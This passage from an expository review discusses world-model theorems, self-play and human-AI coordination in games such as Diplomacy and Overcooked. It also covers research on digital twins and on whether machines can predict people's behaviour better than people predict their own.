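Their proof shows much less than that, because it covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) explain in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Among regulators that do a job equally well, the simplest must behave like a coarse-grained version of the system it regulates. A more complicated regulator could do the job just as well without being a model in this sense.

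The theorem also sets a strange standard for doing the job well. A good regulator is one that minimises the entropy of the outcome, which measures how much the outcome varies:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero whenever the outcome is always the same, even if it is bad, so an office that answers every letter exactly one year late would count as a perfect regulator by this measure.

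*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds that the "model" may be empty. On its reading, Conant and Ashby showed only that the regulator responds to each situation in a fixed way, and that response may be the same for every situation. For example, a receptionist who sends every visitor to the same waiting room achieves a perfectly regular result without knowing anything about the visitors.

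Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement theorem that applies more widely. They call an agent a good regulator if, from at least some starting points, it keeps itself and its surroundings within an acceptable range indefinitely. An observer can always interpret such an agent's internal states as beliefs about its surroundings that the agent updates as its sensors receive new information. But these beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on the observer's choice to describe the agent that way. A machine that hands out queue tickets would have a "model" of the people in the queue, but one with no useful information about them. So under either theorem, a machine can run a stable routine among people without understanding them.

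### The world-model theorem

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a stronger result because their agents have to achieve many different goals. Each agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states and can always see which state the environment is in. It has at least two possible actions, it can eventually get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action leads to a given result never changes.

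A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between sequences, such as either repairing a broken machine or finding an engineer. The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can see what such an agent chooses can work out roughly how its environment behaves. The method resembles finding out what a gambler believes by offering bets. If the agent has to achieve either of two incompatible goals, it will tend to pursue the likelier one, so a series of such choices reveals the odds. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular result, and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then:

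|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a reminder letter gets a taxpayer to pay half the time. If the agent can handle goals of 51 steps with a δ of 0.1, the estimate must be within about 0.11 of the true probability. If it can handle goals of 5,001 steps with the same δ, the estimate must be within about 0.011. So the behaviour of an agent that is good at long and varied tasks must reflect roughly accurate odds.

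The theorem guarantees much less about rare events. If only one letter in a hundred provokes a formal complaint, the 51-step agent's estimate can be off by 0.021, more than twice the true probability. The agent could behave as if complaints never happened and still meet the standard. This is a serious gap for institutions because much of their work consists of unusual cases.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if it only pursues immediate results. Even when it does this perfectly, one can't infer useful limits on the probabilities from its choices.

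They tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions. But they still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

### When the environment contains people

If an agent works among people, the results of its actions include how those people respond. An agent that could steer a ministry through many long and varied projects would presumably have to behave in ways that reflect how officials react to orders, delays and bad news. This counts against the most extreme kind of bypass, in which a machine does everything an institution does without any model of people.

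The theorem also gives some support to the view that social skill follows from general intelligence. Richens and colleagues point out that a world model can support social cognition, among other abilities. They suggest that such abilities could arise from the need to achieve simple goals, without special pressure from social life.

But a predictive model need not resemble human understanding. If an agent's goals concern only whether tenants pay their rent, it needs to know how likely a tenant is to pay after a phone call. It doesn't need a concept of shame or of the fear of eviction if it can predict payment without one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly describes models that represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful. Richens and colleagues claim only that an agent's choices contain the information,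 not that the agent plans with its model or knows anything in a deeper sense.

The model may not even include causes. Suppose tenants who miss appointments also tend to be behind with their rent. An agent can use this pattern without knowing whether debt makes people avoid the office or missing appointments gets them into debt. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can achieve its goals perfectly without answering such questions, as long as its environment stays the same. In earlier work, Richens and Everitt found that an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. A housing office has to adapt to a new benefits law every few years, so it needs a causal model.

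People also fit the theorem's assumptions badly. Tenants' intentions are partly hidden, and tenants change their behaviour once they learn how a system treats them. A follow-up paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to environments that the agent can only partly observe. Changes in behaviour are harder to allow for, because earlier probabilities may no longer be correct.

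Richens and colleagues expect realistic conditions to make general competence harder to achieve. If nobody can learn how a situation works, no agent can be reliably good at long projects in it. This is consistent with the view that the best human teams can't be outperformed by much. But human institutions don't meet the theorem's standard either, so a machine could outperform them without meeting that standard.

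Some developers have taken the theorem as a reason to teach models about their environments directly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites it to support training a language model to predict what happens next in the text-based environments where AI agents work.

### Why self-play needs no knowledge of people in some games

Machines learned to beat anyone at chess and Go through self-play, training only against copies of themselves. Both are two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player gains the other loses.

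The game of matching pennies shows why this is possible. Two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One player wins a penny if the choices match, and the other wins it if they differ. If the first player chooses at random, with equal chances, and the opponent chooses heads with probability q, the first player's chance of winning is:

½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½

In matching pennies, a player who chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability will break even on average, however the opponent plays. A machine can learn this strategy by playing against itself, then use it against a child, a psychologist or another machine with the same average result. But the strategy doesn't exploit an opponent's mistakes. Against someone who always chose heads, it would still only break even, while a player who noticed the habit could win every time.

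Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that self-play can in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computing power and memory. In a balanced game, the resulting strategy won't lose on average to any opponent.

In a simple game, two players each choose left or right, and both score a point only if they choose the same side. A system that trains with copies of itself might settle on left and score every time. If it plays with people who always choose right, it scores nothing. More self-play won't help, because nothing in the rules favours right over left. The system could guarantee half a point on average by choosing at random, but to do better it has to find out what people do.

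In this game, the system could learn what people do by watching them once, without knowing why they prefer right. But real tasks involve many conventions. If a task had ten independent conventions with two options each, a system that chose at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching people on all ten. Language has far more conventions, and Bakhtin and colleagues note that a system trained from scratch in a cooperative game with free conversation would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

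Human mistakes can also help a machine in a competitive game but hurt it in a cooperative one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of each. In the competitive game, the machine plans for its opponent's best reply and expects 3 points, but it gets 7 when the human blunders. In the cooperative game, the machine assumes its partner will make the best move and expects 8 points for both, but they get only 1 when the human blunders.

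### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time, and a unit often needs another player's support to succeed. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) describes the game as designed so that no player can win without help. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages and can signal their intentions only through their moves.

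Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a system called DORA entirely by self-play. They first tried a two-player version, France against Austria. In 26 games against top human players, DORA averaged a score of 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. Even in this two-player game, DORA was more exploitable than it had to be in theory. Another program, which the researchers trained specifically to exploit DORA, won about 90% of their games.

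DORA did less well in the seven-player game, where a player as strong as the others would score about 14.3%. One DORA scored 11.0% among six copies of SearchBot, a program that had learned from human games, while one SearchBot scored only 1.1% among six DORAs. A DORA from one training run also did badly among six from another, scoring between 3% and 8%. This suggests that DORA's difficulty wasn't simply that human-like players were weak or irrational.

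No people played in those seven-player games. Skill could partly make up for unfamiliarity with the other players' habits. DORA scored 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, a weaker program that imitated human play.

In their 2022 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues kept self-play but penalised the system for straying too far from human play. During training, each player tries to maximise:

expected score − λ × D(π ‖ τ)

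Here π is the player's own strategy, τ is an imitation of how people play, and D measures how far π departs from τ. A player with a large λ mostly copies people, while one with λ close to zero chooses whatever it predicts will score best. The researchers gave the simulated players a range of values for λ to allow for different styles of human play. Their system, Diplodocus, used a low value when choosing its own moves, so it predicted that others would play much like people but could play better than they did.

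The researchers tested Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one AI system and six humans, and each of the four AI systems played 50 games. Two versions of Diplodocus scored 27% and 26% on average. A system that had learned the best reply to a straightforward imitation of people scored 23%, and DORA scored 13%.

The two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third in skill among the 43 participants who had played at least five games. Each score had a standard error of 4 points, so the ranking doesn't prove that they were better than the best humans. The top version's lead over DORA is more convincing because it is nearly three standard errors. A contractor also ended some of the first 80 or so games too early, though this affected more than one system.

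Starting from human games was not enough to keep a system's play close to human play. The researchers also trained a system that first imitated people and then improved by self-play without the penalty, and its play diverged from human play as training went on. Language models may face a similar risk, since they first learn from human writing and are then often trained for results. If that training rewards only results, they could lose some of what they learned about people.

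*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a system that played the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in private. Cicero learned from about 125,000 online games, about 40,000 of which included conversations, for a total of 12.9 million messages. Each turn, it predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversations and chose good moves in response. It then wrote messages that fitted its plan, and filters removed many that made no sense or revealed too much.

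Cicero played 40 games in an online league, and no message during the games showed that any of its 82 opponents had realised it was an AI. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and came second of the 19 participants who played at least five games.

Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra (2025), in *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence*, report that Cicero's approach has been called an elementary theory of mind. Cicero estimated what the sender of a message would do, partly from whether the sender would gain by breaking the agreement, but did not try to decide whether the message was a lie. It considered conversations only for their effect on the current turn's moves and had no model of how they might change a relationship later in the game. It still negotiated at a strong human level with a much simpler model of people than a good diplomat has,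 but it needed an enormous record of human play to build that model.

A machine can also make itself easy to understand, which may require less knowledge of people than understanding them does. Harré and colleagues describe S#, an algorithm from Crandall and colleagues that chooses between strategies to suit its partner and the game. In repeated games, it cooperated with people about as well as people cooperate with each other. Cooperation became much more common when it could exchange non-binding messages with its partners. Similarly, Shoresh and colleagues found that, with language models, being predictable mattered more than predicting others.

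### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues studied cooperation without competition, using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it, and both get the same points. The researchers collected about 16 games between humans in each of five kitchens and trained a simple model to imitate the players. They then trained one system to work with this imitation, and trained other systems only with AI partners.

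In the main test, 60 people each played in all five kitchens with one type of system. The system trained with the imitation did best in three kitchens and about as well as its best rival in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant. In some kitchens, it and a human partner also did better than two humans playing together.

Systems trained by self-play made some odd mistakes. In a kitchen with two pots, one system kept waiting for its human partner to deliver soup from the top pot while the partner was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, some systems acted as if everyone would walk round in the same direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

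People learned to work around these habits, which may be why self-play did less badly with real people than with simulated ones. Institutions often benefit from this kind of adjustment, as when people learn which box to tick on a confusing form. A machine that understood people poorly could also get by, partly because people had learned how it behaves.

An inaccurate model of people can also do harm. When Carroll and colleagues gave a planning program an inaccurate model of its simulated partner, the program got stuck in loops. They also considered whether their main result might have arisen only because the imitation exposed the system to more varied situations, regardless of whether it resembled real people, but they thought this was unlikely.

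*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) strengthened the case that an AI can work well with people without a model of them. Its method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains a varied set of AI partners by self-play and keeps early, clumsy versions of them as well as the skilled ones. A new system then learns to work with all of them, without any human data. When paired with people in a cooking game, it scored significantly higher than both systems trained by ordinary self-play and systems trained with an imitation of people. The human players also strongly preferred it.

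This is the best evidence from these games that a machine can work well with people without first learning about them. But practice with a wide range of partners rewards a system for responding to what each one does, so the result doesn't show that a machine can ignore its partner. For example, a system that had practised with some partners who chose left and others who chose right could watch which side a new partner chose and choose the same one.

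The method probably works in Overcooked because a small kitchen offers few sensible ways to share the work, so a varied set of machines will include some that play much as a person does. Varied machines are much less likely to arrive at English grammar or the customs of a particular court.

Fictitious Co-Play also struggles when a human partner wants something other than points. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. The system added onions anyway, which made the soups worthless. To fix this, the researchers trained with simulated partners that had their own preferences.

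Other researchers looked for ways to learn more from less human data. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) assumed that people act more like perfect players than like random ones. Its models needed far less human data because they used it mainly to learn how people fall short of perfect play.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports tests of four systems with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, only CoMeDi, which had learned several different conventions, did better with people than an expert human partner did, and the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Participants followed different conventions, so a system that had learned only the most common one would have failed with some of them.

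In *CooT* (2025), the system does more of its learning during the game, using recent play with a new partner to work out how to coordinate with them. Carroll and colleagues proposed something similar in 2019. CooT's approach relies less on prior knowledge of people in general and more on learning quickly about one person. It is better suited to working with a new colleague than to handling a single call from a member of the public.

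### Institutional tasks and the games they resemble

Some institutional work resembles matching pennies because the institution faces an opponent who gains by guessing what it will do. If a customs service always opens the same kind of container, smugglers will soon use other kinds. If it chooses at random with suitable probabilities, smugglers can't outguess it. A machine could calculate those probabilities from what smugglers stand to gain and what searches cost, with little insight into smugglers as people. But this work isn't strictly zero-sum, because a search that delays an honest importer leaves both the importer and the service worse off.

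Apart from legal costs, a lawsuit over a fixed sum resembles a zero-sum game between two parties. A judge decides who wins, and the words of a contract mean what courts have taken them to mean. If two copies of an AI argued only with each other and had no human rulings to learn from, they could develop brilliant arguments that no court would accept.

In other work, everyone wants the same result, but things can go wrong when people expect different things of one another. When one hospital shift hands over to the next, "comfortable overnight" has to mean the same to both nurses. Practice with varied machines might be enough for a robot that shares a corridor with porters, but a system that writes handover notes needs to learn how the ward uses words. The ward has years of notes to learn from, so the system may learn this easily and without much insight into the nurses.

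Simple tasks with immediate results, such as choosing which appointment reminder to send, come closest to the case where Richens and colleagues found that an agent needs no world model. A record of which reminders worked may be enough, unless each message affects how people respond to later ones. In that case, the system has a long-term goal whether or not its designers gave it one.

Coalition talks, wage bargaining and budget disputes between departments are more like the game Diplomacy. Each side needs partners who might later desert it, so it has to predict what particular people will do and persuade them that it will keep its promises. The AI system Cicero did this in anonymous games that lasted about two hours. Unions and employers know each other and bargain repeatedly, so a union that feels cheated in this year's pay talks can hold it against the employer next year.

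## Whether a machine can model people better than they model themselves

A wage negotiator would have a great advantage if he could predict better than the union's leader which offer she would finally accept. This is possible, since people often accept things they were sure they would refuse. A machine that could do this with most people would model them better than they model themselves. Some people's beliefs about themselves, or self-models, are so inaccurate that a machine with only a limited understanding of people might predict their choices better than they can.

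### What would count as beating a self-model

Many researchers test a machine by having it fill in a questionnaire as a particular person would, then comparing its answers with that person's own. This kind of test can't show that a machine models people better than they model themselves, because the person's answers are the standard. If a woman says she trusts the courts and the machine predicts that she doesn't, its answer counts as wrong, even if she would never take a dispute to court.

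People don't always repeat their own answers, however. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had 1,052 American adults take the same survey twice, two weeks apart. On average they gave the same answer 81% of the time, which is their test-retest consistency. A language model that imitated them matched 69% of their answers. To allow for people's inconsistency, the researchers divide the model's figure by the participants' own:

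normalised accuracy = 69% ÷ 81% ≈ 0.85

A model with a normalised accuracy of 1 would predict people's answers as well as people repeat them. The model scored 0.85 by getting 69% of the answers right. Random guessing would have got about 27% right, for a score of 0.33.

A model can in principle predict a person's answers more accurately than their test-retest consistency, which researchers usually treat as the ceiling. Suppose a man has a 90% chance of saying yes whenever he is asked if he is happy at work. Two of his answers will agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, while a model that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time. Its normalised accuracy is 0.90 / 0.82, or about 1.1. The model scores higher because it leaves out his random variation. This is useful, but it reveals nothing about him that he doesn't know.

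Only predictions of behaviour can show that a machine models people better than they model themselves. A woman and a machine can both predict whether she will vote, find a job or still be going to the gym in March, and both predictions can later be checked against what she did. People who retake a questionnaire aren't predicting their behaviour, so even a model that reproduced their answers as accurately as they did would not have been tested against their self-models.

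### How well people know themselves

People are often wrong about their own motives. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour with the same general theories an outsider would use. But people can be wrong about why they do something and still correctly predict that they will do it.

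Self-forecasts have different faults. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000), 83% of students predicted that they would buy at least one daffodil at a coming charity sale, but on average they predicted that only 56% of other students would. 43% actually did.

Of every 100 students, 83 expected to buy a flower and only 43 did, so at least 40 must have been wrong about themselves. Somebody who had never met them and predicted that none would buy one would have been wrong about 43. The students' estimate for their peers, 56%, was a better guide. A forecaster who gave every student that chance of buying would have had a Brier score of about 0.26, where lower is better, while the students' yes-or-no predictions about themselves would score at least 0.40. So a machine could have predicted the students better than they predicted themselves by assuming that each was like the others.

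People may also have the right information and not use it. Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross (1999) asked students, their roommates and their parents how long the students' dating relationships would last. The students were more confident than the others but generally less accurate. Yet the students' ratings of the quality of their relationships were better than the roommates' and parents' ratings at predicting which relationships would survive. A machine might therefore predict well by asking people how things are going and ignoring what they expect to happen.

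Some parts of people's models of themselves are much harder to beat. Simine Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, compared 165 people's ratings of themselves with ratings by friends and strangers, and tested them all against behaviour in the laboratory. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and related traits. Friends were better judges of intelligence and creativity, and everyone judged talkativeness about equally well. Vazire argues that anxiety is hard for others to see, and that the wish to be clever distorts people's view of their own intellect. Anxiety would probably be as hard for a machine to judge as it is for a friend, unless people confided in the machine or it could measure something like their heart rate.

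### Simulations of particular people

A digital twin is a model that receives data about one person and has to answer or act as that person would. To build their twins, Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to each participant for about two hours about their life history and opinions on public issues, then gave a language model the whole transcript. A model given only a participant's age, gender, race and politics had a normalised accuracy of 0.71. Using the interview instead closed about half of the gap between that score and participants' own consistency.

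In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. The model matched 60.4% of participants' answers when it had only demographic facts and 72.8% when it had the interview and answers to other survey questions. A smaller model trained on participants' answers reached 75.2%. Participants matched their own answers 79.5% of the time, and dividing the three scores by that rate gives normalised accuracies of about 0.76, 0.92 and 0.95.

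The model found some answers in the transcripts and inferred others. For instance, a participant who mentioned being a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

The twins did much worse at predicting what people did with money. Participants played five economic games, including one in which a player divides money with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' average error was between 0.27 and 0.29, whether or not they had the interviews. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people understand themselves without showing how they act when money or reputation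 is at stake.

If that is right, a twin built from what people say about themselves faces a serious obstacle to predicting them better than they predict themselves, because it starts with their self-models, including the mistakes. A student who tells an interviewer that she always supports charity sales would probably get a twin that buys daffodils. To do better, the machine would need data on how far people like her usually fall short of what they say, or a record of what she did last year.

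Between the original study and its revision, three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour.

Other researchers have found digital twins less impressive. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions. The same people took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. The researchers also tested simpler versions built with less information about each person. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale, and the correlation shows how well a model ranked people relative to one another.

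| What the model used | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

A model given no data about the person was almost as accurate as the one that scored 0.748. The benefit of the extra data is clearer in the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. The researchers compare this correlation to the one between height and intelligence.

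The two research teams also calculated correlations differently in their original studies. Park and colleagues compared each person with their twin across many questions, while Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and compared many people with their twins. The first method can give a high correlation even when a model predicts the same answers for everyone. Almost everyone likes holidays more than parking fines, so a model that predicts this will match the pattern of almost anyone's answers. An institution choosing between applicants needs the kind of accuracy that the second method measures.

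Psychological tests show a similar difference. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports that twins from six models were about 68% to 72% accurate on a set of decision problems, but their correlations with people on single questions were mostly below 0.30. The twins were also less prone to some common human reasoning errors. Roughly 45% of people usually refuse the vaccine in one problem, but twins from five of the models refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. Another problem asks how many African countries there are after showing a misleading figure. People's guesses usually shift towards that figure, but twins from three of the models mostly ignored it and gave the correct answer, 54.

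A machine that can produce the right answer can still learn to predict the wrong answers people give. The newest DeepSeek model that Zhang and Ma tested reproduced 11 of 16 human effects, compared with 5 to 7 for the others. But these results show that greater general ability doesn't automatically make a model better at predicting people, since a more capable system may need to make more allowance for their errors.

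The kind of data matters as well as the amount. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's social-media posts and had them complete a personality test as those people. The posts didn't consistently improve the results, and neither did adding more of them. The models often placed people with very high or low scores too close to the middle. These were older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so newer ones might get more out of the same posts.

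### Models trained on human responses

General-purpose language models learn to produce useful text, which differs from predicting what a particular person will do. Some researchers therefore train models directly on people's responses. Centaur, an early example, learned from Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments.

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on the same data. Size made little difference when the models predicted the choices of new participants in experiments from the training data. Eight of the models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, typically gave 58% to 60% probability to the choice a person actually made, about the same as Centaur, which has 70 billion. Such similar results suggest that these models were all near a limit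 on how predictable those choices are.

In 18 new experiments, the same models typically gave the choice people actually made a probability of 36% to 45%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the experiments differed. But the models' results varied much more this time, and the larger models did clearly better. Oh and Gobet conclude that their models' estimates of the limit are trustworthy only for the kinds of experiment in the training data. This matters for institutions because a new benefit or court procedure puts people in a situation that no earlier experiment quite matches.

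In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Chiron on a wider range of material, including questionnaires, personal writing and social science experiments. Given some of a person's answers or writing, Chiron predicted their other responses with an average accuracy of 0.504 across 29 subject areas, while leading general-purpose models scored between 0.393 and 0.418. Chiron outperformed those models even in subject areas left out of its training for this task.

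This is a large improvement, but most of the "behaviour" Chiron predicted was answers to questionnaires. In a typical example, the model sees a man's views on family and work and has to predict how he will rate the morality of cheating on tax. His answer may be a poor guide to whether he cheats. So Chiron provides good evidence that training on human responses helps a machine imitate what people say, but much weaker evidence that the machine could predict what people will do better than they can themselves.

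### Populations and individuals

A machine can predict a population's behavior well without being able to predict what any one person in it will do, just as a tax office can estimate how many people will file late without knowing which ones. But that estimate doesn't help the office decide whom to remind.

Language models have been good at some population-level tasks for a while. *Can AI Understand Human Personality?* (2024) compared models with people at predicting how answers to different personality questions correlate, such as whether people who enjoy parties also tend to be tidy. GPT-4o did better than about 96% of lay people and 70% of academic experts, and Claude 3 Opus did better than about 95% of the experts. The task favours machines, because few people ever need to make such estimates. Predicting what most people consider acceptable is another task of this kind.

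The value of a model's general knowledge of people is harder to measure. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) proposes measuring it as an "equivalent sample size", the amount of task-specific data an ordinary statistical model would need to predict as accurately. For example, if a ministry would have to survey 500 households to match a language model's predictions about savings, the equivalent sample size would be 500 households. When the paper applied this measure to a long-running American survey of household finances, the equivalent sample size was large for some economic variables and much smaller for others.

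Across 164 outcomes, the average answer from Peng and colleagues' digital twins differed from the human average by about 0.35 standard deviations, which the researchers calculate is roughly the error expected from asking ten people. A ministry could survey ten people in an afternoon, but the twins can answer questions that would be unethical or very slow to put to real people.

Training on past experiments improves these predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 people in 210 experiments and used the data to train models called SOCRATES. In experiments the models hadn't seen, the best one matched the spread of human answers 26% more closely than the same model before this training, and 13% more closely than GPT-4o.

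The SOCRATES models received only demographic facts about each participant, which limits how well they can predict individuals. Two 42-year-old women with the same income, race and politics may give opposite answers to a question. Without more information, no model can be right about both, however well it predicts the proportion of such women who will say yes.

### Realistic answers and real effects

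A model can describe people accurately and still be wrong about how an institution's actions, such as sending a leaflet, will change their behaviour. Suppose residents' average rating of a flood tax is 60 out of 100 without a leaflet and 62 with one. A simulation that predicts 59 and 64 is within two points both times, but it puts the leaflet's effect at five points when the true effect is two. A simulation that predicts 50 and 52 is ten points too low both times but gets the effect exactly right.

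Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects in social science experiments*, used three language models to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who took part in an experiment testing 11 ways of encouraging concern about the climate. The models predicted people's responses almost as well as simple regressions fitted to human data, but their errors in estimating the effects of the 11 methods were on average 2.1 times as large. Across countries, the correlation between the realism of the simulated responses and the accuracy of the estimated effects was only 0.10.

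Showing the models examples of similar people's responses made the simulated responses more accurate, but it made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. The simulations also overstated the connection between belief and action. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was 0.11 among the real participants but 0.39 in the basic simulations. Epley and Dunning's students made a similar mistake when they overestimated how far good intentions would lead to good deeds.

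Li and Ji tested small and fairly old models, so the size of the errors may not apply to current ones. But in the revised version of Park and colleagues' study, digital twins given full interviews and survey answers still exaggerated the effects in five experiments by a median factor of 4.9. The twins ranked the effects well, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effect sizes, though five experiments are very few.

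Specialised training seems to help a lot. Ye and colleagues trained Chiron partly on simulated participants whose answers matched the published results of real experiments. On 25 effects from studies it hadn't seen, its average error was 0.224 standard deviations, compared with 1.254 to 3.895 for general-purpose models. But psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small, so Chiron's average error is still about as large as many of the effects a ministry might hope to find. The ministry could use Chiron to drop bad ideas for leaflets before a trial, but it would still need to run the trial.

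### Self-forecasts against records and algorithms

No published study seems to have compared a modern language model's forecasts of people's behaviour with those people's own forecasts. The digital-twin studies compare machines with what people say or how consistently they act. But researchers have compared self-forecasts with simpler methods of prediction.

Voting is a good test of self-prediction because official records show who voted. *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, And Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased* (Rogers and Aida, 2013) compared what people told telephone interviewers before an election with whether they voted. Many who said they would vote didn't, and many who said they wouldn't vote did. In an earlier version of the paper, which covers 29,403 people and three elections, between 29% and 56% of those who said they wouldn't vote did so.

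Records of past voting predicted turnout substantially better than people's own predictions. Asking people whether they had voted in one earlier election predicted turnout as well as asking whether they would vote in the coming one, so they hadn't forgotten their past. Like the students asked about their relationships, they had useful information about themselves but didn't fully use it.

A clerk with a list of past voters could predict whether most people will vote more accurately than they could themselves, and a machine could do the same without understanding voters. Using records of past behaviour is probably the easiest way for a machine to predict people better than they predict themselves, and it should work wherever behaviour is habitual and recorded. It works badly for things people do once, such as emigrating.

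Listening to people can also reveal things their words don't. In *Unacquainted Callers Can Predict Which Citizens Will Vote* (Rogers), campaign callers rated how likely people were to vote after those people had said they would. People rated certain to vote were twice as likely to do so as those rated unlikely. A second study traced the callers' success to non-verbal signs of uncertainty and deception. So ordinary social understanding can also correct people's predictions about themselves, even between strangers on the telephone. A machine could perhaps learn to detect the same signs, but it would need recordings of the voices, which a voting register doesn't contain.

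*Predicting Re-Employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023) offers the most direct comparison, using three forecasts of whether newly unemployed people would have a job within six months. The forecasts came from the unemployed people themselves, their caseworkers, and a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, trained on official records. The self-forecasts and caseworkers' assessments sometimes contained information that the algorithm missed.

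This result shows that official records leave something out. A man may know that his brother-in-law has promised him a job, and a caseworker may have noticed that he has stopped opening his letters. The result doesn't show that people know their own prospects better than the algorithm does, because a forecast can contain extra information and still be less accurate overall. The employment office would probably do best to combine all three forecasts, provided people have no reason to give false answers, as they would if a gloomy forecast got them a place on a good training course.

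Machines may soon have much more detailed records of individuals. In *Before You Say It*, Samaradivakara, Liang and colleagues (2026) had 14 people wear a smartwatch that recorded their conversations for 7 to 10 days, producing over 1,000 hours of speech. A language model looked for patterns in each person's behaviour, such as deflecting criticism from a boss but not from a friend. It then predicted what the person would try to do next in a conversation, such as reassure someone or change the subject.

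These predictions scored 0.597 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.463 when the model had only the current conversation. When the researchers gave it another participant's patterns instead, the score fell to 0.460, so the patterns held information about particular people. Another language model did the scoring, though 40 human raters largely agreed with its rankings. Participants also marked 114 of the patterns as things they wanted to change. They might have learned about these patterns from the system, or they might have known about them for years. To find out, Samaradivakara and colleagues would have had to ask participants to predict their own next moves as well.

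### Life outcomes

Detailed records don't guarantee accurate predictions over longer periods. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Matthew Salganik and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams were given data on more than 4,000 American families. The data included nearly 13,000 variables covering the years from a child's birth to age nine. The teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

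The organisers measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best teams reached only about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error was about 11% smaller than it would have been from guessing the average. The winning models were only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables.

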